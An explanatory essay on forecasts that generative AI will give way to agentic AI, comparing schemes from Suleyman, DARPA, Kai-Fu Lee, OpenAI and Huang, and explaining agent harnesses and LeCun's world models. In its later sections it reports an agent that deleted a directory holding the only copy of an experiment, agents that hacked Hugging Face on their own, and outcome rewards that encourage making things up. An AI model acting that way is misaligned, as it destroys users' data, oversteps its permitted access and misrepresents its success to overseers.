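# Is generative AI a phase? Forecasts of a shift from content generation to autonomous action

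## What does it mean to call generative AI a phase?

Generative AI refers to models that produce new text, images, sound or code from patterns learned from data. In September 2023, DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told MIT Technology Review that generative AI was a phase and that the next would be "interactive AI", software that carries out tasks for people. The industry now calls such systems agents, and the category agentic AI. Suleyman's claim could mean that a different technology will replace the current one, that people will use the same technology for something else, or merely that the vocabulary will change.

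The interview appeared on 15 September 2023, and its best-known phrase, "just a phase", is probably Heaven's wording rather than Suleyman's. In the introduction, reprinted by OODA Loop (2023), the phrase appears without quotation marks, as Heaven's report of what Suleyman had told him. Three days later, Business Insider's *The next phase in AI is interactive bots that'll carry out tasks* (2023) presented the sentence as a direct quotation.

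The Independent's *ChatGPT AI is about to be eclipsed by 'interactive AI'* quotes Suleyman at length on three waves of AI. The first was classification, in which a computer learned to sort images, sound and language, for example by giving a photograph the label "cat". The second, under way in 2023, was generation, in which a computer takes in data and produces new data. The third would be interaction, in which people would talk to an AI and it would act for them, dealing with other people and other AIs along the way. In the excerpt that the Genetic Literacy Project (2023) published, the user supplies only "a general, high-level goal" and the system uses all its tools to pursue it. Suleyman called existing technology "static" because it does roughly what its user tells it to do, and he expected the next kind to have some freedom to act.

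He was also describing his own product plans. Suleyman was then chief executive of Inflection AI, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi, and he said in the same interview that the company was going to do this with Pi, though it had not done so yet. When Pi came out in May 2023, it could only hold a conversation, and Suleyman told Kahn (2023), in *DeepMind cofounder’s new A.I. chatbot is a good listener*, that carrying out tasks was a "secondary phase". Kahn noted that Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and ChatGPT with the right add-ons could already do a little of what Inflection had in mind. The three waves were therefore a company roadmap as well as a forecast for the field, though Suleyman's commercial interest does not make the forecast wrong.

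### From a travel plan to a booked trip

Most of the systems discussed here are built on a language model, a generative model that produces text piece by piece. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text, adjusting it to predict which piece comes next. To answer a question, the model estimates which pieces are likely to follow the text so far, picks one, adds it and repeats until the answer is complete.

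An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and takes a series of actions with tools, using the result of each action to choose the next. A tool is any other software the system can operate, such as a search engine, a calendar or a payment form.

Suppose somebody wants to spend four days in Lisbon in May for under 900 euros. A chatbot writes a plan with a Thursday flight, a hotel near the river and a day trip to Sintra, but the user has to carry it out. They open the airline's website, find that the Thursday flight is full, and ask the chatbot for another version.

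An agent gets the same request, plus access to a flight search, the user's calendar and a payment card. It searches for flights, finds Thursday full and tries Friday. The calendar shows a meeting on Friday morning, so the agent picks the evening flight. Then it compares hotels, asks the user to approve the total, pays and saves the confirmations.

Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, a review of the academic literature, use much the same example to distinguish generative from agentic AI. They call generative AI reactive and agentic AI proactive, which overstates the difference, since the booking agent also waits until somebody gives it a goal. The main difference is how much the system does between one human message and the next. An agent's mistakes are also more serious, because a bad booking wastes money, while a bad itinerary wastes a few minutes. Suleyman, by then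 head of AI at Microsoft, conceded to Bloomberg (2025) that the company's experimental shopping agent could buy the wrong thing, and said it asked for permission before each action.

### Three readings of "superseded"

On the strongest reading, generative models will stop being the basis of leading AI systems, much as vacuum tubes gave way to transistors. Top-ranked systems whose core had never learned to generate text, images or anything else would be evidence for this. The reading fails if the leading agents still call on a language model to choose each step. Headlines with words like "eclipsed" suggested this reading, but Suleyman does not seem to have held it. In a talk four weeks after the interview appeared, he described the interactive wave as one in which "you can use that generative AI" to get feedback from other AIs and from people (Economic Club of New York, 2023). The moderator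 then asked him about a view she attributed to the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, that large language models were more or less a distraction. He answered that they were working incredibly well, though he saw some risk in the whole field converging on one design.

A weaker claim is that the main use shifts. The models stay, but people use them mostly to carry out tasks and less to produce content on request. Usage data would confirm this if delegated tasks overtook requests for text and images. The claim would be wrong if the use of agents grew but ordinary chat grew just as fast and kept the larger share. Companies often talk in these terms. In September, Montti (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent* that Gemini was moving beyond answers towards getting things done, citing an interview with the laboratory's head. This describes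 the product's direction but doesn't show how people use it.

Sorting the uses is also harder than the Lisbon example suggests. Some products search the web for fifteen minutes and then produce a long report. The output is generated content, but the process is that of an agent. Coding raises the same problem, because a program is both text and a means of doing something. Anyone measuring the shift has to decide beforehand how to classify such cases.

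The change may also be only in the label, with attention, marketing and budgets moving to a new term while the systems and their uses stay much the same. Evidence for this would be products sold as agents that turn out to be chatbots or fixed scripts. If most of these products choose and carry out steps that last year's products could not, this interpretation is wrong.

There was a motive for a new word in 2023. Thubron, in *DeepMind co-founder predicts "third wave" of AI*, set Suleyman's forecast against three straight months of falling traffic to ChatGPT's website and a general cooling of excitement. Surveys that ask companies whether they have "agents" do little to show whether the change is more than a new name. Raji and Bashir cite figures from the consultancy KPMG in which the share of organisations that had deployed agents rose from about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 42% in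 the third. A jump of that size in six months could reflect rapid adoption, or managers applying a fashionable name to software they already had.

### Why nobody can score the claim as Suleyman made it

A forecast needs a resolution criterion, a condition set in advance for deciding whether it came true. Suleyman's three waves have none. He gave no date for the third, interactive wave, no measure of its arrival, such as users, money, hours or products, and no threshold. An optimist can therefore say the wave arrived when an agent first booked a flight, while a sceptic can wait until most people have stopped typing questions into chatbots.

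At the Economic Club he did add a date. He said models would "start to be able" to use tools, make phone calls and send emails, and that this wave was coming "in the next two years". But "start" is a very low bar, and on a lenient reading the forecast was already true when he made it. ChatGPT could work with outside software through its add-ons, and in July 2023 OpenAI had given it Code Interpreter, a feature that lets it write and run programs.

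Suleyman made a more exact forecast in June 2023, when he proposed a "modern Turing test" in which an AI would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million by inventing a product, planning the business, finding a manufacturer and selling the item online. According to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), he expected a system to pass within two years. The forecast has a dollar target and a deadline, but no rule on how much human help the system may have or whether one success in a thousand attempts would count. His later forecasts are less exact. In December 2025 Bloomberg's interviewer asked whether she could be buying her Christmas presents through an autonomous agent a year later, and he called it "highly likely". The date is clear, but the forecast would come true whether one early adopter made a single purchase this way or half of all shoppers did.

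### What counts as an agent

Even a forecast with a date and a threshold can be judged both true and false if people disagree about what "agent" means. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a technical meaning: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." The large language model (LLM) requests an action, the surrounding program executes it and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met. Willison had avoided the word for about two years because everybody seemed to mean something different by it, and had once collected 211 definitions from the public. He quotes a 1994 paper that already compared "what is an agent?" to the embarrassing question of what intelligence is. The government of Singapore also concedes, in a 2026 framework for agentic AI quoted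 by Raji and Bashir, that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent".

A month after Willison's post, Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, set a much more demanding standard in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said an agent is "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". By that standard, he thought, the agents of October 2025 did not work, because they lacked intelligence, could not learn on the job and were poor at operating a computer. He guessed that fixing all this would take about ten years, so he spoke of a "decade of agents", whereas others in the industry had promised a year of agents.

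Karpathy and Willison were looking at the same products. Karpathy used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex every day and called such tools extremely impressive. Willison (2025) replied that agents able to replace people were definitely not arriving in 2025, but that coding agents that run tools in a loop were "here already". He drew the same distinction in his December review of the year, *2025* (Willison, 2025), where he marked his own January prediction that agents would not happen as half right. The science-fiction assistant that does anything its owner asks had not appeared, but systems that do useful work through tool calls over many steps had.

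Karpathy and Willison give different reasons why agents fall short of the employee definition. Karpathy's objections are technical, and better models could remove them. Willison's main objection is that nobody can hold software accountable, since a person can take responsibility for a mistake but putting an AI on a performance improvement plan makes no sense. If accountability is part of the definition, better models alone could not meet it, and predicting when such agents will arrive means predicting changes in law and company practice.

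### Forecasts that could be scored

Under the narrower, tool-using definition, each of the three readings can become a forecast that an independent reader could check. The thresholds below are arbitrary, but it matters that they are set before the result is known.

- Replacement of the technology: on 31 December 2028, at least five of the ten highest-scoring systems on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a ranking of AI models, run on a core model that its developer did not train to generate text, images or other data. The developers' technical documents decide. A system whose developer discloses nothing counts as generative.
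- Shift in main use: in the last quarter of 2028, more than half of the weekly users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude together give the system at least one task a week in which it takes five or more actions with tools before the user writes again. Usage data from the three companies decide, and the forecast is void if any of them publishes none.
- Change of label: at the end of 2027, inspectors draw 100 products at random from those that a large software marketplace lists as "agents", and set each a task of several steps. The label reading holds if fewer than half of the products use the result of one step to choose the next.

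Whether the forecast about use comes true could still depend on the measure chosen. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and providers often bill by the token. Willison notes that coding agents use enormous numbers of them on hard tasks. A modest number of programmers with agents could therefore account for most of the tokens while most people went on asking a chatbot for recipes and cover letters. The main use would then have shifted by token count but not by number of people. The definition matters as much. If "takes five or more actions with tools" became "does a job that a firm would otherwise hire an intern for", the forecast could fail on the same data that had confirmed it.

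## Who divides AI into phases, and what do they say comes next?

Suleyman's three waves followed several similar schemes. John Launchbury, an office director at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, had presented three waves of his own by 2016, when a blogger reported on them in *Three waves of AI*. The investor Kai-Fu Lee counted four waves in 2018. OpenAI ranked AI systems on five levels in 2024, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA has listed three or four phases, depending on the speech. They define a phase differently, so they disagree about what comes next.

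### DARPA's waves of technique

Launchbury's waves differ in how a system gets its knowledge. As he explained in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017), first-wave programs run on rules that experts write by hand. For TurboTax, for example, tax lawyers and accountants turned the tax code into rules that the software applies to a customer's figures. Such programs reason well about a narrow subject, but they cannot learn and they process raw images and sound poorly. The second wave uses statistical learning, in which engineers set up a model and adjust it on thousands of examples until it gives the right answers. Face recognition works this way.

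The third wave, contextual adaptation, was mostly a research goal in 2017. When a second-wave system labels a photograph "cat", the only explanation it can give is that "cat" had the highest probability. Launchbury wanted a system whose explanation would include the ears, paws and fur. He also wanted it to learn from one or two examples, whereas handwriting recognition needed 50,000 or more.

Launchbury's best evidence that the waves are real is a DARPA contest to build cars that could drive themselves about 150 miles through the desert. In 2004 no car got further than eight miles, because the cars' vision software could not reliably tell a shadow from a rock. In 2005 five cars finished. He credits the switch to machine learning, though a second year of engineering presumably helped too.

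DARPA also used the scheme to help decide what to fund. In September 2018, DARPA (2018) announced more than $2 billion for "AI Next", a campaign to move beyond second-wave techniques towards contextual reasoning. In slides prepared a month later, DARPA (2018) dated the first wave from the 1960s to the 1980s and the second from the 1990s to "now", and marked the third as "emerging".

ChatGPT, released four years later, does not fit this scheme. It uses second-wave techniques, but scaling them up produced two of the abilities that Launchbury had reserved for the third wave. Language models can often pick up a task from one or two examples in the user's request, and they will give reasons for an answer when asked, though these may not be the real reasons.

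### Lee's waves of application

Lee (2018), who ran Google China before he became head of the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, adapted the essay *The Four Waves of A.I.* from his book. It sorts AI by what companies do with it and where the data come from. Internet AI learns from clicks and purchases to choose what a website shows each visitor. Business AI looks for patterns in a company's own records, such as which borrowers repay their loans. Perception AI adds cameras, microphones and other sensors. Autonomous AI combines all of these with movement, as in a car that recognises a red octagon as a stop sign and brakes.

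All four waves depend on deep learning, the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data, which Lee called the field's only true breakthrough in 60 years. He wrote that the waves were "happening simultaneously", so one does not end when the next begins. *The Era of AI*, a set of slides by Lee (2020), gives their start years as 1998, 2004, 2011 and 2015. By those dates, autonomous AI had begun three years before his essay, where he still called it the most difficult wave. When an interviewer in BCG's *How AI Will Reshape Companies, Industries, and Nations* asked when perception and autonomous AI would come of age, Lee replied that they were "already arriving". His scheme has no phase for generating text or images.

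### OpenAI's levels of ability

The public knows OpenAI's five levels through the press. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists them from the company document as chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, the last meaning AI that can do the work of an organization. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward ‘human-level’ problem solving*, the company presented the levels to employees at a meeting in July 2024, planned to share them with investors and considered them a work in progress. Executives placed OpenAI on level 1, close to level 2.

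The two accounts set different standards for agents. The document defines them as "systems that can take actions", a standard that ChatGPT with Code Interpreter arguably met a year before OpenAI presented the levels. Bloomberg describes level 3 as systems that can spend several days taking actions on a user's behalf, which no product could do reliably in 2024. Fortune (2024) warned that the tiers might make OpenAI's progress look more systematic and metrics-based than it was. Bloomberg treats the levels as steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI that does most tasks better than people, while Axios calls them five levels of AGI.

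OpenAI's September 2026 announcements were also hard to place on the five-level scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. That meets much of the description of level 3 and some of level 4, although OpenAI's own data showed that its agents rarely did high-level planning. The company plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a firmer date than any of the levels had. OpenAI also said that month that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, marked the beginning of the "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026), which put a single threshold in place of the five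 levels.

### Huang's moving boundary

Huang ran NVIDIA, whose chips train and run much of the world's AI, until the company announced his resignation in November 2026. He discussed the phases of AI in successive keynotes, so comparing the keynotes shows whether his line between "now" and "next" moved.

At the CES trade show in January 2025, NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang named perception AI, then generative AI, and said "we're entering the era" of physical AI, meaning AI that acts in the physical world. The summary by NVIDIA (2025) mentions agents among the products, but his list has no separate phase for them. In the same speech, he called physical AI the "next frontier" and said the breakthrough for general-purpose robots was "just around the corner".

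Two months later, at NVIDIA's own GTC conference, he added a phase. Rev's transcript, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2025), lists perception, generative, agentic and physical AI, in that order. He now described agentic AI as the breakthrough of the past two or three years. In January he had said the industry was entering physical AI, but now he called it "the next wave", though he added that it was "already happening".

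At CES in January 2026, Huang returned to three phases, which Expansión's *Nvidia en CES 2026* (2026) lists as perception, generation and physical AI. He changed the sequence again at GTC in March. In the transcript from NVIDIA (2026), the generative era begins with ChatGPT at the end of 2022, followed by reasoning with OpenAI's o1 model and then AI that can "actually do work" with Anthropic's Claude Code. A year earlier, he had described reasoning as the foundation of the agentic phase, but here it was a separate stage. Later in the speech he described robots as "physically embodied agents", and in a video for the same keynote he said that "the first global rollout of physical AI at scale is here".

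Huang therefore described sometimes agents and sometimes physical AI as the current phase, but he always placed generative AI in the past. His audiences may partly explain this, since CES is a show for consumer devices and cars, while GTC draws developers and the companies that build data centres. His change from calling physical AI "next" to calling it "here" could also reflect real progress, since NVIDIA had signed up more carmakers for its self-driving system by 2026. But he never said how many robots or driverless cars would mark the start of the phase, so nobody can tell how much of the change reflected progress rather than presentation.

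By June 2026 the last two phases had begun to merge. At the Computex trade show, Huang described a single agentic pattern for the cloud, the PC, the car and the humanoid robot (James, 2026, *Jensen Huang says 'every edge device will become autonomous'*). In October he described AI differently again, telling an audience in Berlin that it was no longer a tool but part of the machinery of factories "producing intelligence" (Kerravala, 2026, *Nvidia turns the AI factory into a product*).

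### What the schemes share and where they conflict

The table compares the four schemes with a more recent one. Maureen Costello, a vice-president at Google Cloud, presented the newer scheme at a conference in South Africa in October 2026 (Malinga, 2026, *Workplace enters AI’s third wave*).

| Author and year | Phases | What comes next | Dates given | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Launchbury, DARPA, 2017 | Handcrafted knowledge, statistical learning, contextual adaptation | Systems that explain their decisions and learn from a few examples | None in 2017; a year later DARPA dated the second wave "1990s - now" and called the third "emerging" | The agency funds research and needs a case for its budget |
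| Kai-Fu Lee, 2018 | Internet, business, perception, autonomous AI | Robots and vehicles that sense and act | Start years of 1998, 2004, 2011 and 2015 | Heads a firm that invests in technology companies |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators, organizations | Reasoners, then agents | None | Sells AI models and planned to show the levels to investors |
| Jensen Huang, NVIDIA, March 2025 | Perception, generative, agentic, physical AI | Physical AI | Only rough ones, such as "the last five years" for generative AI | Sold the chips on which every phase runs |
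| Maureen Costello, Google Cloud, 2026 | Software as a tool, AI assistance, agents | Agents that take over whole assignments | None | Sells agents and the computing they need |

All five placed a turning point in their own present. Launchbury described the "advent" of the third wave, and Lee thought AI had just moved from an era of discovery to one of implementation. OpenAI placed itself on the cusp of its next level, Huang spoke of an inflection point, and Costello said "we are entering the third wave". They spoke over a period of nine years, and it would be odd if each happened to be speaking at the start of a new phase. Speakers with something to announce also have good reason to say that the new phase is starting now.

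The schemes conflict because Launchbury divides AI by technique, Lee by application and OpenAI by ability. Huang's phases come closest to a division by market. In March 2025 he told his audience that each wave "opens up new market opportunities for all of us". A self-driving car belongs to Launchbury's second wave, Lee's fourth and Huang's physical phase, but it has no obvious place on OpenAI's scale. The 2023 version of ChatGPT would be second-wave for Launchbury, missing from Lee's scheme, level 1 for OpenAI and generative for Huang. "Third wave" has meant explanation to DARPA, sensors to Lee, interaction to Suleyman and delegated office work to Costello.

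Only a scheme that divides AI by technique could describe generative AI being replaced by another technology, and none of the later schemes divides it that way. Huang said in March 2025 that the fundamental technology was "still the same", since a reasoning model also predicts the next token, but that the tokens now made up the steps of an argument instead of a one-shot answer. His agentic phase is a claim about what people can do with generative models.

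### Are phases a sound way to describe AI?

Phases can mark real changes in what systems do. Five driverless vehicles crossed the desert in 2005, after none had managed it the year before. The chatbots of early 2023 could write a program but left the user to run it, while Claude Code, as Huang described it, compiles and tests its own code and tries again. The word "agentic" describes that difference for someone choosing between the two products.

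Organisations also use views about phases to decide where to put money, and DARPA based a $2 billion campaign on one. OpenAI gave up video generation to concentrate on a personal assistant and on AI that solves hard problems for its users. Its president, Greg Brockman, attributed the change to "the phase of the technology" in an interview with Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, and said the company did not have enough computing power even for those two aims. OpenAI's change is a clear case of a company moving from generating content towards carrying out tasks, though it does not show that users are doing the same. Brockman also said that text models would go all the way to AGI, so OpenAI was betting on a new use for the same technology.

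Dividing AI into phases can also lead funders to spend money badly. In 2018 DARPA wanted to move beyond statistical learning, which then produced the largest advance of the following years. The agency was right that the systems of the time could not explain themselves or adapt, but it expected a different kind of model to fix this. The programme's page, *AI Next Campaign*, describes the third wave as a future its technologies have yet to bring about.

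Most people who divide AI into phases admit that the phases overlap, which gives critics of such schemes a starting point. Launchbury called handcrafted knowledge "still hot" and pointed to a DARPA contest in which rule-based programs had found security flaws in software. His director, Arati Prabhakar, used the same waves in her slides. Her *Powerful But Limited* labelled them "three waves of AI technology (so far)" and described the first as "still advancing". Lee's four waves are meant to run side by side. The word "wave" allows for this overlap, which headlines declaring an era over leave out.

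People also name phases in retrospect, which makes the past look neater than it was. Conscious Entities' *Third Wave AI?* (2018) objected that DARPA's first wave "smooshes together a messy history of some very different approaches". The forecasts in these schemes are less tidy and less reliable, so a neat account of the past is little reason to trust them. In 2017 and 2018, neither Launchbury nor Lee had a phase for generative AI, which other schemes had to include within five years.

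Some of the people forecasting a new phase stand to profit from it. In March 2026 Huang said he could see at least $1 trillion of demand for NVIDIA's systems through 2027, and a new phase that needs more computing than the last would help sustain that demand. Costello cited a 14-fold rise in the tokens that Google's platform processed between February and August 2026 as evidence for her third wave, though a few heavy users can drive up that count. But she also warned companies that they could not buy transformation and would get little from agents unless they reorganised their work. DARPA had no product to sell, yet its forecast of the next wave was no better than the vendors'.

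Computer Weekly's *Gartner declares ‘agentic AI’ the next step function* reports a 2026 conference talk in Sydney by Erick Brethenoux, chief of research for AI at the consultancy Gartner. He said that generative AI had advanced the field "to some amount", but that agentic AI was "a step function", a sudden jump. Brethenoux, who had lived through two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell, also warned that relying on a single approach to AI had historically been a mistake. He said that one school of thought typically claims victory, although most successful projects combine several. He also expected a trend towards combining neural networks with symbolic logic, which amounts to Launchbury's first two waves working together.

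These two positions are compatible if the jump is in what systems can do and the warning is about how to build them. A company could see agents as a large step forward and still keep its rule-based software for payroll, where the rules are known and a mistake is expensive. Gartner sells advice to such companies, so it has an interest in both the excitement and the caution.

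## Do agents replace generative models or run on them?

Most agents on sale in 2026 run on language models, and each action they take starts as text the model generates.

### A bug fix, step by step

Suppose an online shop promises free delivery on orders of 100 euros or more, and a customer complains that she paid for delivery on an order of exactly 100 euros. A programmer pastes the complaint into a coding agent and asks for a fix.

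The language model cannot open the shop's files itself. An ordinary program, which engineers call the harness, sits between the model and the computer. It gives the model general instructions, a list of tools with the inputs each one needs, and the complaint. The model generates text piece by piece, as it would in a chat, but part of that text names a tool and its inputs in a fixed format. The harness reads that part and runs the tool.

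1. The model writes that it should find where the shop calculates delivery, and requests a file search for "free delivery". The harness runs the search and adds the result, two file names, to the model's input.
2. The model requests the first file, and the harness adds its contents. One line waives the charge when the total is greater than 100.
3. The model writes a short test with an order of exactly 100 euros and asks the harness to run it. The test fails, which confirms the fault.
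4. The model generates a corrected line, "greater than or equal to 100", and requests the edit.
5. The model requests a run of all the shop's tests. One old test now fails, because its author had assumed that a 100-euro order pays for delivery.
6. The model looks up the shop's terms, corrects the old test and runs everything again. All the tests pass.
7. The model writes a summary that contains no tool request, so the harness stops the loop.

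The model generated the search request, the new test, the corrected line and the summary in the same way. Without the harness, its output would have identified the line to change, and the programmer would have done the rest. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a harness.

The model generates everything in an agent's run except what the computer sends back. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, divide each step into a thought, an action and an observation, and only the observation comes from outside the model. They collected 2,518 agent runs, which averaged 28 steps on a test that uses real bug reports and 33 on command-line tasks. The longest run had 200 steps. The models came from the Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi families, which also power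 chatbots.

The review *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) describes the step from generative AI to AI agents, in a table, as language models gaining the ability to call external tools. It lists generative AI, AI agents and agentic AI as successive eras, each overcoming the limits of the one before, but it dates the first two as running "to present".

### From scripts around the model to skills inside it

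A model that has only been pretrained on text makes a poor agent. Given a bug report, it may write another bug report instead of fixing the bug. Developers had to add planning, tool use and memory. *Beyond Pipelines* (Sang, Xiao et al., 2025) describes how they did this first with hand-built pipelines around the model and then by training the abilities into it.

| Ability | Built around the model | Trained into the model |
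|---|---|---|
| Planning | A separate planning program, later prompts that ask for reasoning step by step | OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning |
| Tool use | One structured request per turn, later prompts that set up a loop of thought, action and observation | OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's K2 learned when and how to call tools |
| Memory | Summaries of the conversation so far, and searches in a database of past exchanges | Models that accept much longer inputs, and models that learn when to store or retrieve information |

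Sang and colleagues also express the difference in symbols, writing π_θ for the policy of a language model with parameters θ. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In a pipeline, the agent's action is a = f(π_θ), where f is the hand-written logic that controls when the model is called and how its output is used. In what they call a model-native agent, π_agent ≡ π_θ, meaning the agent's policy is the model's policy.

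A pipeline for the delivery bug might search, read, edit and test in a fixed order. It would get stuck if the fault lay in a database setting that no file mentions. A model that has learned to choose its own steps can check the database. Research agents have also moved from fixed pipelines to models that choose their own steps. Google's first Deep Research product, which searches the web and writes a report, relied on an engineered pipeline, while OpenAI trained a version of o3 to plan the whole search itself.

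Reinforcement learning made most of this possible. Developers had previously trained models to imitate worked examples, which suits short answers. But nobody has millions of complete records of people fixing bugs, with every search and mistake included, and paying experts to write them would cost far too much. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and is rewarded for the result, so no human has to show it the right steps. It might try the delivery bug eight times and pass the tests three times, and training then makes the choices in those three attempts more likely.

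The method works best where a computer can check the result. Sang and colleagues warn that rewarding outcomes may reinforce lucky guesses and so lead a research agent to make things up more often. They also warn that nobody has a good automatic measure of whether a report is insightful.

Their equation also overstates the model's role, since an agent still depends on its harness. Wang and colleagues scanned the records of 58 failed runs by Magentic-One, Microsoft's multi-agent system, and found that in 26 of them the model provider's content filter had cut off the lead agent. The harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

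A model that has practised fixing thousands of software bugs is still a generative model in the ordinary sense, since it started from patterns in human writing and produces its actions as text, token by token. But it does more than predict internet text, because its training has rewarded it for completing tasks.

### Why agents built before language models failed

Researchers tried to build agents first. Karpathy worked at OpenAI when much of the field was training neural networks to play games, starting with Atari games around 2013, and he told Patel that this focus was "a misstep". His own project was part of Universe, in which an agent operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. He wanted an agent that could do an accountant's work, but he now thinks it was so early that nobody should have been working on it.

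He blames rare rewards. An agent with no prior knowledge presses keys and clicks at random until something earns a reward, which almost never happens on a web page. If a form takes ten correct actions and the agent has 20 options each time, a random attempt succeeds about once in ten trillion tries. The network learns nothing from the failures because they all earn a reward of zero.

A language model starts with much better guesses. Its training text included many pages about forms, buttons and error messages, so it will usually type a name into the box marked "name", and some of its early attempts succeed. Reinforcement learning can then build on those successes. Karpathy points out that this is why developers now train computer-using agents on top of a language model.

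This is a participant's explanation after the fact, and it applies to open-ended work more than to games. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, but there a computer could play at great speed and every match had a clear result. Still, the explanation fits the order of events well. People had been trying for years to build agents that could use ordinary software, and those agents arrived after language models did.

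Karpathy does not think today's models are the final form either. He says that models gain both knowledge and general problem-solving methods from the internet, and he suspects that the knowledge holds agents back when they face something unfamiliar. He would like to remove most of it and keep the problem-solving methods, which he calls the "cognitive core".

### LeCun's case for world models

Yann LeCun expects a different kind of AI to replace generative models. He won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, and then founded AMI Labs to build an alternative to language models. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said that the next kind of AI would need a new name because it was "probably not going to be generative in the sense that we understand it today" (World Economic Forum, *Debating Technology*).

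The alternative is a world model, which *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) defines as a model that takes the state of the world at time t and an imagined action, and predicts the state at time t + 1. A system with such a model can plan by trying out sequences of actions inside it and picking the one whose predicted outcome comes closest to the goal. A robot clearing a table could work out, without trying it, that pulling the cloth would break the glasses.

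LeCun says a pure language model has no such search. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent with a full disk deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent completed its assignment, and the test scored the run as a success. A system that had predicted the consequences of deleting the directory might have left it alone.

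LeCun also argues against simply training generative models on video. A language model can give each possible next word a probability because the number of words is limited. A video has far too many possible next frames for that, and most of their detail, such as the exact movement of leaves, is unpredictable. In his design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network converts the input into an abstract description and another predicts the next description. The first network learns to leave out unpredictable details. LeCun compares this with the ideal gas law, which predicts pressure from temperature without tracking individual molecules. The main technical danger is "collapse", in which the first network gives the same description for every input, making prediction trivial and useless.

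At Davos he added an argument about the quantity of data. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or about 10^14 bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, which also comes to about 10^14 bytes. He concludes that text alone will never lead to human-level AI. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, but it does show how much information text leaves out.

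Yann LeCun has both delayed and weakened his forecast that people will stop using current language models. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern*, a set of notes on a May 2023 talk, reports his prediction that in five years no one in their right mind would use them, which puts the deadline in May 2028. At Davos in January 2025, he gave them a "shelf life" of three to five years and repeated the five-year prediction, which moved the deadline back 20 months to January 2030. He also added a qualification, "not as the central component of an AI system", according to AIwire's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). Language models could therefore survive as part of another system.

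His tone has hardly softened. In September 2025 he told a New York University seminar that these models "are doomed" (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*). In an April 2026 lecture at Brown, he called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In June he allowed that better language models could be one path, though "kind of a slow way" (Observer, *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race*, 2026).

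His criticism holds up best in the physical world. In October he told an audience in Seoul that robots still cannot do what a ten-year-old can, and that no car drives itself everywhere, though teenagers learn to drive in a few hours of practice (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026). In the same talk he said language models excel at coding and mathematics.

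LeCun's view of agents has fared worse. At Davos he said that nobody knew how to do agentic AI, and that language models were not capable of reasoning or complex planning. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he discussed an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. He blamed badly designed containment and said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", which seems hard to reconcile with his claim that language models cannot do complex planning.

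AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but it has not yet shown that world models can do better. Tech Times, in *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), reported that preprints from LeCun's circle supported the choice of what JEPA learns to predict but showed that current models remained brittle. In September the Saudi newspaper Okaz, in *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, relayed a TechCrunch report in which co-founder Michael Rabbat said the company was still researching and building. The report gave no product plans or timetable.

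### Do small errors doom long runs?

LeCun's best-known objection to language models is arithmetical. Notes on his July 2023 keynote at MIT, *Objective-Driven AI*, give it as a formula. If e is the chance that any one token is wrong, an answer of n tokens is right with probability

P(n) = (1 − e)^n

and this shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The same formula applies to the steps of an agent. At 99% success per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 0.99^100 of the time, or about 37%. The chance of success drops below half at step 69.

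The formula treats every error as fatal, but the bug-fixing agent above hit a failed test at step 5 and fixed the problem at step 6. If an agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance of a fatal error at each step falls from e to e(1 − r). The table shows the effect when e is 1%.

| Share of errors repaired | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 37% | under 0.01% |
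| 30% | 81% | 50% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% |

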